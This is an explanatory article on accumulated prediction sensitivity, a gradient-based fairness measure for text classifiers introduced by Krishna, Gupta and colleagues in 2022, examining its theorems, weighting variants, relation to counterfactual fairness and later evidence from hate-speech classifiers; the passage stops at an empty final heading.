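# Rahul Gupta and accumulated prediction sensitivity, a fairness measure for text classifiers

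## The paper, its authors and the ideas of fairness behind it

Accumulated prediction sensitivity is a measure of fairness for text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity*. The measure gives a single prediction a number that estimates how much the prediction depends on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender that should not affect the decision.

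Suppose an occupation classifier receives the biography "she studied at Harvard Medical School and practices dentistry" and returns the label "nurse". Krishna and colleagues use this case as an example of a biased prediction because the biography fits a doctor better and the error is linked to the person's gender. The label alone doesn't show whether the classifier relied on "she" or is poor at telling medical occupations apart. To find out, an auditor has to determine which parts of the text affect the output. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues proposed computing how much the output would change in response to a small change in each word's numerical representation, giving the most weight to the words that carry gender.

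The group argued that most existing measures suited one type of model or one application, that few had been compared with human judgments of bias, and that their relation to the formal definitions of fairness was unclear. Measures built on error rates also need the correct answers, which a system in live use does not have. The new measure does not need them, and the group supports it with two theorems and a study with human annotators.

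### The authors and their other work on fairness

Satyapriya Krishna led the work. The paper lists Krishna at Harvard University and notes that Krishna did the research while at Amazon. Rahul Gupta, the second author, worked at Amazon Alexa AI, the research group for the company's voice assistant, as did Apurv Verma and Jwala Dhamala. Yada Pruksachatkun contributed while working at Amazon, and Kai-Wei Chang worked at both Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper appeared in Dublin in May 2022 at the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing.

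Several of the same people had already tried to measure bias in text that a model writes. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), with Gupta as last author, collected 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia, covering 43 groups in five domains (profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology), and scored the continuations that language models produced. As in the 2022 paper, the team checked its automatic scores against crowd workers' ratings and measured gender in two ways, by counting words such as "he" and "she" and by a method that also picks up words indirectly linked to gender. At the same ACL meeting as the 2022 paper, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), including Gupta, presented *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, which compared measures of bias inside a language model with measures of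 bias in the tasks people build on it. Across 19 models the two kinds did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for noisy test data and mismatched metrics. A good score on one fairness measure is therefore weak evidence about another, and a new measure needs an outside check. The team wrote in Amazon Science's *Advances in trustworthy machine learning at Alexa AI*, its account of the research from this period, that "even knowing how to quantify fairness is a challenge."

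Gupta is now a senior science manager and leads responsible-AI work in Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence organization, according to Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*. He has a doctorate from the University of Southern California. He previously designed language-understanding models for scale and speed at Amazon, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On his own page, Gupta describes his research focus as responsible AI for large language models, including BOLD and the work on fairness evaluation metrics. He also leads TrustNLP, a workshop series on trustworthy language processing. In his remarks to Amazon Science, he discusses evaluation in general but not this measure. He recalls that the Alexa group worked on policies, their implementation and methods to evaluate whether they were effective, and that it "developed some muscle on defining how RAI [responsible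 AI] should be done".

### Three definitions of fairness

Definitions of fairness for classifiers usually concern the probabilities used to choose the label. A classifier with K categories returns K probabilities that add up to 1, and the category with the highest probability becomes the label. In an invented example, the output for the dentist's biography might be 0.55 for "nurse", 0.35 for "dentist" and 0.10 spread over all other occupations. If changing "she" to "he" lowered the probability of "nurse" to 0.50, the label would still be "nurse", and an auditor who looked only at labels would miss the pronoun's effect.

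Statistical parity is a standard of fairness for groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines it as requiring that the people who receive a given classification have the same demographic make-up as the whole population, so that each group receives the classification at the same rate. An auditor can check this from a table of predictions, without knowing why the classifier made them. But equal rates can coexist with glaring unfairness to individuals. A firm could make offers to equal shares of two groups and deliberately pick the least suitable members of one. Likewise, an occupation classifier could label the same share of men and women "nurse" and still mislabel a woman dentist because of her gender, if it made enough errors about men to balance the rates.

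Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness as the remedy: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar predictions. Their formal version starts from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, near 0 for people who are alike in the respects that matter and near 1 for people who are very different. The classifier M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and D measures the distance between two such distributions. The requirement is

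D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

A bound of this kind, called a Lipschitz condition, limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and D is the standard statistical distance, the probability of any outcome can differ between them by at most 0.1.

A classifier can satisfy this condition trivially by treating everyone identically, so Dwork and colleagues ask for the most useful classifier among those that satisfy it. They also showed that this individual standard guarantees statistical parity between two groups only if the groups are already close under the chosen distance, d, meaning that little movement would turn one group's distribution of members into the other's. The standard therefore depends almost entirely on d. Dwork and colleagues call the availability of this distance one of the most challenging aspects of their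 framework, and they imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose one. Defining it is even harder for text, since it is far from obvious how to measure the distance between two biographies "with respect to" the occupation of the people in them.

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a hypothetical version of the same person instead of with someone else. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that, given a person's protected attribute a and other observed attributes x, the probability of each possible prediction be the same whether the protected attribute is set to a or to any other value a′. Setting the attribute means intervening in a causal model, which consists of unobserved background factors and a set of equations for how each observed variable arises from its causes. To calculate the effect, one infers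 the background factors from what one knows about the person, overwrites the protected attribute, and recomputes everything that depends on it, including the prediction.

The third step distinguishes the definition from simply editing one field of a record, and Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with car insurance. Aggressive driving causes accidents, and aggressive drivers also tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour does not use race but still overcharges that group. If a driver had belonged to another race, the car might have been another colour and the premium different. Car colour is a proxy, a feature that is not itself protected but is correlated with a protected attribute. In the linear version of the example, leaving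 out race causes the unfairness, and adding it as a second input repairs the prediction, because the regression can then separate the part of the colour preference that comes from race from the part that comes from aggression.

All this depends on having the causal model, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. For the dentist's biography, the model would need equations for how gender shapes a career and how people write about men's and women's careers, and it is hard to see where anyone would get those equations.

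### A word-swap test for text

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) avoided the need for a full causal model by changing words in the text instead of attributes of the person. They started with a classifier for toxic comments that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. Their test takes a list of identity terms, swaps one term for another wherever it occurs in a text, and compares the two outputs. A classifier f passes if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every swapped version x′, where ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. To score a single text, they average the absolute difference over all its swapped versions. The difference for the pair above is 0.96.

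The test is easy to run, and anyone can understand a failure. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it is narrower than counterfactual fairness in general. They also point to pairs of sentences that ought to get different outputs, which they call asymmetric counterfactuals. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scored them equally would serve the vulnerable group badly. To partly address this, Garg and colleagues focus on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, where they expect fewer such pairs.

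For gender in biographies, a more important limitation is that the word-swap test changes only the words on its list, so a classifier that infers gender from a sport or a field of study can still pass. One remedy that Garg and colleagues tried, called blindness, replaces every identity term with the same neutral marker before the classifier receives the text. A blinded classifier passes the test perfectly because both versions of the sentence become identical. They note that it may still discriminate through other signals associated with the missing term.

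Krishna and colleagues used this test as the baseline for their measure. Their version of the test swaps gendered words for their counterparts, turning "She practices dentistry" into "He practices dentistry", and adds up the absolute changes in probability across all categories.

### Prediction sensitivity

The measure builds directly on *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (Maughan and Near, 2020), work from the University of Vermont that an Amazon Research Award partly funded. Maughan and Near wanted a number for each prediction that required neither a distance between people nor a causal model. They used a partial derivative, which is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising one input by 0.01 moves the probability of "nurse" from 0.550 to 0.552, the partial derivative with respect to that input is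 about 0.2.

For a trained network F and a protected attribute a among its inputs, Maughan and Near define prediction sensitivity as

|∂F/∂a|,

the absolute value of the derivative, so that a push in either direction counts. The calculation costs little. Neural-network software already computes derivatives during training, to find out how each internal weight affects the error, and the same routines can give the effect of each input on the prediction.

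Maughan and Near tried the idea on the Adult data, a standard set of personal records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their network, trained with no correction for bias, had a disparate impact of 0.53 on gender, which on the usual definition means that women received the favourable prediction at about half the rate of men. They then computed the sensitivity of every test prediction to gender, discarded the predictions above a threshold, and measured group fairness again on the rest. As they lowered the threshold, both statistical parity and disparate impact improved.

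This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. It comes from one small network and one dataset and leaves out the effect on accuracy, and a deployed system cannot simply discard its difficult cases. There is also a less interesting explanation for part of the result. In a two-way classifier with the usual S-shaped output function, every derivative tends to be largest when the probability is near one half, so a filter on sensitivity will remove many borderline predictions whatever role gender plays in them. The experiment does show that a score computed for one person at a time can rise and fall with the established group measures, as Maughan and Near hoped.

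They advise against comparing scores across models, because the scale depends on the network and 0.1 may be low for one model and very high for another. Their more serious warning is about proxies, which they call "redundant encodings", a term from Dwork and colleagues. The derivative with respect to gender measures only how the network uses the gender field itself. A network that ignored that field and relied on a correlated one would get a low score and could treat women just as badly. There was some sign of this in their own results. Of the 14 features in the Adult data, "relationship", whose values include "husband" and "wife", had the highest average sensitivity.

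Proxies are unavoidable in text, because a biography has no gender field. It has pronouns, perhaps a first name, and many words weakly associated with one gender or the other. Ngong, Maughan and Near (2020) stated in *Towards Auditability for Fairness in Deep Learning*, a follow-up on the same method, that their approach did not apply to natural language for this reason. They left correlated features and implicit protected attributes to future work. To apply the derivative to text, Krishna and colleagues first had to decide which words in a passage should count as indicating gender, and by how much.

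## How the measure is computed and what its theorems prove

Krishna and colleagues compute how sensitive a prediction is to every word and then decide how much each word should count. A classifier first converts each word into an embedding, a list of D numbers that represents the word. D is 300 in the embedding that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* A text of N words therefore enters the classifier as D × N numbers, and the classifier f returns K probabilities, one per class. Accumulated prediction sensitivity is

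P = wᵀJv.

J is a table of sensitivities with a row for each class and a column for each input number. The entry in row k and column i is |∂f_k/∂x_i|, the absolute rate at which the probability of class k changes as the input number x_i changes. The vector w holds a weight for each class and the vector v a weight for each input number. The weights in each vector are never negative and add up to 1. Written out, the formula is

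P = Σ_k Σ_i w_k v_i |∂f_k/∂x_i|,

which makes P a weighted average of all the entries in J.

The group gives every class the same weight, 1/K, in all its experiments. It suggests that an auditor could give more weight to classes where unequal treatment would do more harm, such as the most dangerous diseases in a medical image classifier. Equal weights make the average small when a change affects only a few of many classes. Suppose a change in one input moves probability only between "nurse" and "dentist", with a sensitivity of 0.28 for each. The average is 0.28 in a classifier with just those two classes, but 0.02 in one with 28 occupations, because the other 26 rows are zero. This is one reason to follow the group's advice to compare P only between models that share the same inputs and classes.

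### Five ways to weight the words

The choice of v determines whether P has anything to do with gender. Krishna and colleagues tested five versions.

| Variant | Feature weights v |
|---|---|
| P1 | The same weight, 1/(DN), for every input number |
| P2 | Weights from a protected status model |
| P3 | The P2 weights multiplied by the embedding values |
| P4 | The same weight, 1/(D·N_g), for the N_g words on a list of gendered words, and zero for all others |
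| P5 | The P4 weights multiplied by the embedding values |

An invented example shows how they differ. A two-class classifier reads "she practices dentistry", and for simplicity each word has a one-number embedding. The sensitivities are 0.30 for "she", 0.05 for "practices" and 0.40 for "dentistry". With two classes, any gain in one probability is an equal loss in the other, so both rows of J are the same and w makes no difference.

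- P1 is the plain average, (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.40)/3 = 0.25.
- P4 selects only "she", the one word on the list, and equals 0.30.
- P2, if the protected status model assigns weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.295.

P1 gives "dentistry" as much weight as "she", although an occupation classifier should respond to "dentistry". Krishna and colleagues include it only as a weak baseline. P4 avoids this problem but depends entirely on its word list, which comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. (Kai-Wei Chang co-wrote both papers.) In the earlier paper, crowd workers supplied separate sets of words gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear", and words gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". A list of the first kind gives "sewing" no weight. If a text contains no listed words, N_g is zero and P4's weight, 1/(D·N_g), is undefined.

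The group's example of a word that word lists miss is "volleyball", which may be associated with women in its data although the word's meaning doesn't refer to them. The group cites Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), who argue in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* that word lists fail because many words are gendered only statistically. In Wikipedia, "cooking" and "danced" are over-represented in biographies of women, and "presiding" and "oversee" in biographies of men. To measure how much gender information such words carry together, Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier, which recognised about 88% of the passages about men and a similar share of those about women. When they removed gendered words and names and retrained it, it still recognised about 82% of each.

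### The protected status model

A protected status model (PSM) is a second classifier, g, which predicts the protected attribute from the text. Krishna and colleagues trained one for each of their two datasets: Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies with occupation labels, and Jigsaw Toxicity, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Each text in both datasets has a male or female label. The PSM has the same architecture as the classifier under test and learns from the same texts. The researchers compute v by taking the absolute derivative of each gender's probability with respect to each input number, summing over the genders, and dividing by the total so that the weights sum to 1.

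If "volleyball" appears more often in texts about women, the PSM can use it to predict gender. Its output then responds to the word, so the word receives weight without anyone having to list it in advance. In the group's examples, the largest weights mostly fell on words such as "she", "her" and "woman", but "social", "architecture" and "cheated" also received noticeable weight. The occupation classifier was most sensitive to words such as "physician" and "executive". P is large only when the classifier is highly sensitive to the same words that receive large weights.

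The PSMs predicted gender correctly for 98.79% of texts in Bias in Bios and 95.39% in Jigsaw Toxicity. At least one of the Jigsaw figures must be wrong, because the paper also reports 95.92% for men and 96.22% for women, and overall accuracy has to lie between the two. High accuracy doesn't guarantee good weights. If a model can predict gender from "she" in most biographies, it may learn little about proxies such as "volleyball". Dinan and colleagues masked the obvious words partly to force their classifier to learn from the rest, and a PSM trained that way might find more proxies.

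With an S-shaped output function, a model that is 99% sure of a person's gender has derivatives about 25 times smaller than one that is undecided. Dividing by the total cancels this effect. *Prediction Sensitivity* (Maughan, Ngong and Near, 2022) uses a nearly identical formula for tables of personal records, but without the division. It multiplies the absolute derivatives of the two models feature by feature and adds up the products, so the score can shrink merely because the second model is confident. However, the division also makes the weights add up to 1 in a text with no clue to gender. P2 then averages the classifier's sensitivity to words that have little to do with gender, and the score can be as high as for a text full of pronouns.

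A PSM also gives weight to words that are legitimately relevant. If the classifier's sensitivity to "dentistry" in the three-word example rose from 0.40 to 0.70, P4 would stay at 0.30 but P2 would rise from 0.295 to 0.355. The formula does not account for whether a word correlated with gender is also a good reason for the prediction.

### Theorem 1 and statistical parity

The first theorem divides the inputs into protected features, x_p, and all the others, x_l, and puts all the weight in v on the protected features. It states that if the classifier satisfies statistical parity with respect to x_p, then P = 0.

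The proof takes parity to mean that f(x_p, x_l) = f(x_p′, x_l) for every alternative value x_p′ of the protected features. If the output never changes with x_p, its derivative with respect to x_p is zero. Every term in the sum for P is then zero, because protected features have zero sensitivity and unprotected features have zero weight, so P is zero.

That condition is invariance, which concerns how a classifier uses its inputs. Statistical parity, as Dwork and colleagues define it, instead requires the distribution of outputs to be the same in both groups. The difference matters whenever an unprotected feature is correlated with a protected one, as the paper's hiring example shows.

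The example has 10,000 synthetic applicants with three features. Experience, x₁, is spread evenly between 0 and 10 years. Gender, x₃, is 0 for men and 1 for women. Hair length, x₂, follows a bell curve with variance 10, centred on 2 for men and on 10 for women. The classifier is

f = σ((x₁ − 5) + (x₂ − 6)),

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. It hires an applicant when f is above 0.5, in other words when x₁ + x₂ is more than 11. Gender does not appear in the formula. With all the weight of v on gender, P is therefore exactly 0 for every applicant. Yet these distributions imply that the classifier hires about 18% of men and 82% of women.

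Krishna and colleagues recommend checking whether the other features vary with gender and, if they do, using the chain rule:

∂f/∂x₃ = ∂f/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₃.

The last factor, the change in hair length per unit change in gender, is not a true derivative because gender has only two values here. The group estimated it by comparing one applicant with the others, dividing each difference in hair length by the difference in gender, and averaging the results, though the division works only for pairs of different genders. It obtained 7.98 for hair length and 0.01 for experience. The paper prints these two numbers in the opposite order, but the larger one must belong to hair length, since average hair length differs by 8 between the genders and average experience does not differ. With the correction, P is above zero and shows the dependence on hair length.

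The correction is rough because the estimate depends on the applicant chosen. It is about 8 for a man with a hair length of 2, but only about 4 for a man with a hair length of 6, so averaging over all applicants would be safer. The size of the corrected score can also mislead. A man with a hair length of 2 and nine years of experience is exactly at the hiring threshold, where σ is steepest, and his corrected P is about 2.0. A man with the same hair length but five years of experience is well below the threshold, and his corrected P is about 0.14. If both had hair 8 units longer, the average difference between men and women, the first man's probability would rise from 0.50 to nearly 1 and the second man's from 0.02 to 0.98. The change therefore matters more for the man with the lower score.

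The paper's second classifier, σ(x₁ − 5), uses only experience. Here the researchers treat both hair length and gender as protected and split the weight between them. P is 0 apart from noise in the estimated derivatives, and the classifier hires half of each gender. Invariance and parity coincide in this case because experience is unrelated to gender.

A classifier can also satisfy statistical parity while P is large. One that computes σ(x₂ − 8x₃ − 2) in effect compares applicants' hair length (x₂) with the average for their own gender (x₃). The quantity x₂ − 8x₃ has the same distribution among men and women, so the classifier hires half of each and satisfies parity exactly. But its output changes with x₃ when hair length stays fixed, and P with all the weight on gender reaches 2.0 at the threshold. Theorem 1 would therefore be false under the usual definition of parity. The full chain rule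 gives zero in this case, because the direct effect of gender (−8) cancels its effect through hair length (+8). To use the full chain rule, however, an auditor has to know how hair length depends on gender, and the formula for P doesn't contain that information.

The theorem supports the claim that a classifier that ignores the protected features gets a score of zero on them. This is narrower than the claim in Krishna's plain-language summary of the paper, which presents the theorem as showing that the measure aligns with group fairness. Even the narrower claim requires the output to stay constant over the whole range of possible inputs. A classifier that gives the same output for "she" and "he" can still have a slope at each embedding, and P measures that slope.

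The narrower claim applies to P4 if the listed words are the protected features. It does not generally apply to P2, because a PSM gives almost every word some weight. If the classifier's output in the three-word example did not depend on "she", P4 would drop to 0, but P2 would still be 0.085 because of the other two words.

### Theorem 2 and individual fairness

The second theorem starts from the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues, with an added constant L that sets how strict it is. Training minimises the classifier's error subject to

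D(f(x), f(x′)) < L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d is the distance between two inputs and D the distance between the two outputs. Krishna and colleagues take both from the family of Lp norms, standard distances between lists of numbers that include ordinary straight-line distance. Under this constraint, the theorem states, P is at most L.

To prove it, choose an x′ that differs from x in a single input number, x_i, by an amount Δ. The distance between the inputs is then |Δ|, and dividing by it gives

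D(f(x), f(x′)) / |Δ| < L.

The distance D, measured in any Lp norm, is at least as large as the change in any one of the K probabilities. Therefore |f_k(x) − f_k(x′)| / |Δ| is also below L for each class k. As Δ shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches |∂f_k/∂x_i|, so no entry of J can exceed L. P is a weighted average of those entries, so it cannot exceed L either.

The proof is sound, and an auditor can use it to refute a claim that a classifier satisfies the condition with a given L. If the claimed L is 0.2, a single text with a P of 0.25 proves the claim wrong. A low P cannot confirm that the condition holds, because averaging hides the largest sensitivity. In the three-word example, P1 is 0.25, but the sensitivity to "dentistry" is 0.40, so L must be at least 0.40.

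Small sensitivities can also add up. A text of 20 words with 300 numbers each has 6,000 inputs. If the sensitivity to each is 0.01, then P is 0.01 under any choice of weights. But shifting all the inputs together slightly, each in the direction that raises the probability, raises it at a rate of about 0.77 per unit of straight-line distance. Combined moves like this are normal in text, because replacing one word with another changes all of that word's numbers at once.

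P also describes the classifier at only one text, while the Lipschitz condition covers every pair of texts. Maughan and Near had already warned that sensitivity could be very low for one example and very high for a slightly different one. Ngong and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the highest sensitivity they found. They acknowledge that when there are many inputs, this sampling can easily miss the region where sensitivity is highest.

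Perhaps the most serious limitation is the choice of d. Dwork and colleagues require a distance that reflects similarity for the task, so for an occupation classifier, two biographies that differ only in a pronoun should be at distance zero. Under an Lp norm on embeddings, the distance between them is positive because "she" and "he" have different embeddings. The constraint therefore lets the classifier's outputs for the two people differ by up to L times that distance, so a classifier can satisfy the theorem's condition without being individually fair in the original sense.

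The group's simulation does little to settle these matters. It uses one feature between 0 and 10, a label that switches from 0 to 1 at 5, and a linear classifier f = θx. As the group relaxed the constraint L from 0 to 0.2, P followed it closely up to about 0.1, the slope that training would choose without the constraint. But P equals the slope by definition here, because with one feature and one slope there is nothing to average.

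### Embedding weights and the bound

Theorem 2 also relies on the entries of v being non-negative and adding up to 1. Krishna and colleagues state that they normalise the PSM's weights, but they describe no second normalisation after multiplying by the embeddings in P3 and P5. Embedding values can be negative and of any size. Suppose two input numbers have weights of 0.5 each, embedding values of 3 and −1, and sensitivities of 0.3 and 0.1. The new weights are 1.5 and −0.5, and P is 1.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40. If L = 0.35, both sensitivities are within the limit but P exceeds it. If the embedding values were −3 and 1, P would be −0.40, although its minimum is supposed to be zero.

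Dividing the weights by their total would not help in the first case, since 1.5 and −0.5 already add up to 1. The group would have to take the absolute values of the weights first, then divide by their total. Unless the group did this without reporting it, Theorem 2 does not cover P3, the variant that agreed best with the human annotators. Theorem 1 still holds for P5 when the listed words are the protected features, because a weight of zero remains zero whatever the embedding value.

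## How sensitivity relates to counterfactual fairness

Neither theorem deals with counterfactual fairness. Krishna and colleagues address it only through their baseline, the word-swap test, which they label "counter-factual fairness" and treat as a competitor to P. The test measures how far the prediction moves after a swap, while P depends on a related quantity, how fast the prediction would start to move if the word's embedding shifted slightly.

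### The slope and the jump

Let x be the embeddings of the original text and x̂ those of the swapped text. For a single class, calculus relates the jump to the slopes:

f(x̂) − f(x) ≈ Σ_i (x̂_i − x_i) · ∂f/∂x_i.

This first-order approximation uses the slope at x all the way to x̂, so it works well only if the two embeddings are close or the function is nearly straight between them.

Suppose a classifier computes σ(10z), where z is 1 for "she" and −1 for "he". At "she", the probability is 0.99995 and the slope is about 0.0005. The approximation therefore predicts that moving two units to "he" will lower the probability by about 0.001, but the probability actually drops to 0.00005. A score based on the slope is close to zero even though the classifier uses only the pronoun.

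The opposite error occurs when sensitivity is high but swapping the words doesn't change the prediction. For example, a classifier that computes 0.5 + 0.3 sin(πz) returns 0.5 for both "she" and "he", but its slope at each word is about 0.94 in absolute value. That slope depends on the classifier's outputs for nearby embeddings, which may not belong to any word.

The first error comes from the S-shaped output function, which is almost flat when the classifier is confident. P differentiates the probability f, but an auditor could avoid the error here by differentiating the log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)). For σ(10z) the log-odds are 10z, which has a slope of 10 everywhere, so the approximation becomes exact. A more general remedy, which P also doesn't use, is to average the slope along the straight line from x to x̂. The average slope times the distance always equals the jump, but this takes several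 gradient calculations instead of one.

P also leaves out signs and distances, so even for a linear function it does not estimate how much the prediction changes when a word is swapped. Suppose replacing "she" with "he" raises one embedding number by 1 and lowers another by 1, and the slope is 0.2 for both. The two effects cancel, so the approximation gives zero. P4, which averages the absolute slopes of listed words, gives 0.2.

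### What a causal counterfactual would change

Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, requires following the consequences of a change in the protected attribute. If the dentist had been a man, the biography might have had different pronouns, but he might also have chosen another specialty, and the writer might have praised different qualities. The word-swap test and a partial derivative both hold the specialty and the praised qualities fixed.

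Besides missing proxies, the word-swap test can produce unnatural sentences. Garg and colleagues mention "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where both the group and the place of worship have to change. Swapping only the first word gives "Jews go to church", and a classifier may react to the odd combination as well as to the group.

Weighting by a protected status model (PSM) lets the measure account for proxies, but the PSM learns correlations, and some of them are not causal. Suppose the women's biographies in a dataset happen to be more recent than the men's and mention podcasts more often. The PSM would give "podcast" some weight. But a particular woman's biography would still contain the word if she had been a man, so a classifier can use it without violating counterfactual fairness.

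The red-car example shows that a prediction can be counterfactually fair and still sensitive to race. Let A be race (0 or 1), U aggressive driving, and X = A + U the preference for red cars, and let the accident rate equal U. An insurer that uses both A and X learns to predict X − A, which equals U. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 also raises X by 1, so the prediction stays the same and is counterfactually fair. But changing A while holding X fixed changes the prediction by 1, and P is 1 under any weights because the slopes for A and X are both 1 in absolute value.

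Now suppose the insurer leaves race out. If A and U are independent and have equal variance, its model learns to predict 0.5X. This prediction is unfair because a change of race moves it by 0.5 through car colour. Changing only the race field, however, has no effect. With X as the only input, P is 0.5. The field swap is therefore wrong about both insurers. P is above zero for the unfair insurer, as it should be, but twice as high for the fair one.

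### Sensitivity as a test of counterfactual fairness

Maughan and colleagues present their PSM-weighted version of the score as a test of counterfactual fairness. They describe the PSM as an overapproximation of the causal knowledge that the definition requires, because it may include correlations that are not causal. They accept that this will produce false positives, but argue that there will be no false negatives as long as the PSM captures the correlations with protected status correctly. They also require the gradients of both models to be informative, which they expect when the gradients are smooth.

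Much of the argument depends on that condition. Even though σ(10z) is mathematically smooth, and even if a PSM correctly identified the pronoun as the only clue to gender, the score would still miss a complete reversal of the prediction. To rule out false negatives, the slope at a person's own record has to be representative of the slope all the way to the counterfactual record.

To test the score, Maughan and colleagues needed to know which predictions were unfair. They trained one classifier on the original data and a second on data altered to make it counterfactually fair. People in the test data who received the same prediction from both classifiers formed the "match set". The researchers treated everyone else as likely victims of a fairness violation and checked whether those people had higher sensitivity scores.

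They began with synthetic data, in which they could control the causes. For the biased classifier, women made up 25% of the people with a positive label and 75% of those with a negative label. For the fair one, they assigned gender at random. They could not control the causes in real data, so they added a copy of every training record with the protected attribute reversed and the label unchanged. They used the Adult income records and COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal suspects will reoffend. Because training involves chance, they ran each experiment 30 times.

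The table shows average areas under the curve (AUCs) on test data that also included the reversed copies, after 10 and 40 epochs (passes through the training data). Here the AUC is the probability that a random person outside the match set scores higher than a random person inside it, so 50% is chance. Results on the original test data were similar.

| Dataset and attribute | AUC after 10 epochs | AUC after 40 epochs |
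|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 59.3% | 69.9% |
| Adult, race | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| COMPAS, sex | 79.4% | 77.5% |
| COMPAS, race | 78.0% | 75.1% |

These scores are better than chance but too low to rely on for individual cases. The Adult results also varied widely between runs. Maughan and colleagues give the spread for race after 40 epochs as "± 0.19", which probably means 19 percentage points, since they describe considerable variability. If so, some runs may have done no better than chance.

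Gupta and his coauthors suggest that the score may have done worse on real data than on synthetic data because the bias was milder or because the match set was wrong. Reversing only the protected attribute leaves features such as job category unchanged, so the supposedly fair classifier can still discriminate through them. They contrast this with FlipTest, an earlier method that uses a generative network to match each person with a realistic counterpart from the other group, so that correlated features change too. The match sets for real data are therefore closer to swapping one field than to a causal counterfactual, and a score that correctly detected discrimination through a proxy could be counted as an error.

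The design is also open to the same objection as Maughan and Near's earlier filter. Slopes are steepest for borderline predictions, which are also the ones on which two separately trained networks are most likely to disagree. Maughan and colleagues report no comparison with a simple measure of the classifier's uncertainty, so it is hard to tell how much the protected status model added.

### Evidence from hate-speech classifiers

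The closest recent evidence for text comes from Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (ICLR 2026). They examined 16 variants of attribution methods, which estimate how much each word contributes to a prediction, and asked whether high attributions on identity words went along with large changes in the prediction under a word swap. They did not test P, and none of their scores used a protected status model.

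The classifiers were BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that the team fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, and three small generative models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that it prompted to do the same. For each comment, the team recorded the largest absolute attribution on any listed identity word. It then replaced those words with terms for other groups and measured the change in the probability of the predicted class. The table shows the correlation between the attribution and this change for race in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments.

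| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Occlusion removes a word and measures how far the output moves, so it captures the effect of a discrete change, much as swapping a word does. The gradient methods start with a slope for each number in a word's embedding. The L2 norm combines these slopes into a length, which is large if any slope is large. The mean lets positive and negative slopes cancel, and it was almost useless, which supports the decision of Krishna and colleagues to take absolute values. The gradient norm is the method most similar to P4.

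A correlation of 0.50 means that the slope accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the jump, and 0.32 means about a tenth. These figures may slightly overstate the relationship. Wang and colleagues calculated a correlation for each combination of group and predicted class and averaged the absolute values, so a correlation in the wrong direction would count the same as one in the right direction.

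Another of their results is more impressive. They split 4,000 Qwen3-4B predictions into halves by gradient norm. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average change under a swap was 5.02 in the high half and 0.09 in the low half. Confident reversals like the one in σ(10z) therefore seem to be rare in this model and task. If they were common, many would be in the low half and its average would be much larger. The result doesn't show that the gradient detects reliance on race in particular, because borderline predictions could again account for it.

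Asking a language model to judge the predictions worked less well. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes had influenced its own answers, it flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and those changed less under a swap than the others. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, flagged 399, and those changed by 4.42 on average, compared with 2.35 for the rest.

The team also computed attributions only on pronouns such as "he" and "her" while still using 222 words per gender for the swaps, and the correlations hardly changed. This result is useful to an auditor with an incomplete word list, but it provides little evidence about proxies because the swaps covered only explicit gender words.

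Slopes can also serve as a training penalty. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues penalised BERT for high attributions on racial terms, using Integrated Gradients, a method that averages slopes along a path. The average change under a swap fell from 3.64 to 2.98, and accuracy fell from 78.97% to 78.37%. In models trained with such penalties, the gradient norm and occlusion still mostly flagged the predictions that changed under a swap, even though training against a score might be expected to make it useless for later audits. Attention scores became much less reliable.

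All these results use the word swap as the standard for unfairness, as other recent work does. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses the same gap to compare Dutch classifiers, and finds that models trained on counterfactual examples did better on the non-toxic class and worse on the toxic one. Agreement with a word swap is evidence that sensitivity predicts how much a classifier's output changes when a word is swapped, but not evidence of causal fairness.

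### Implicit cues and internal directions

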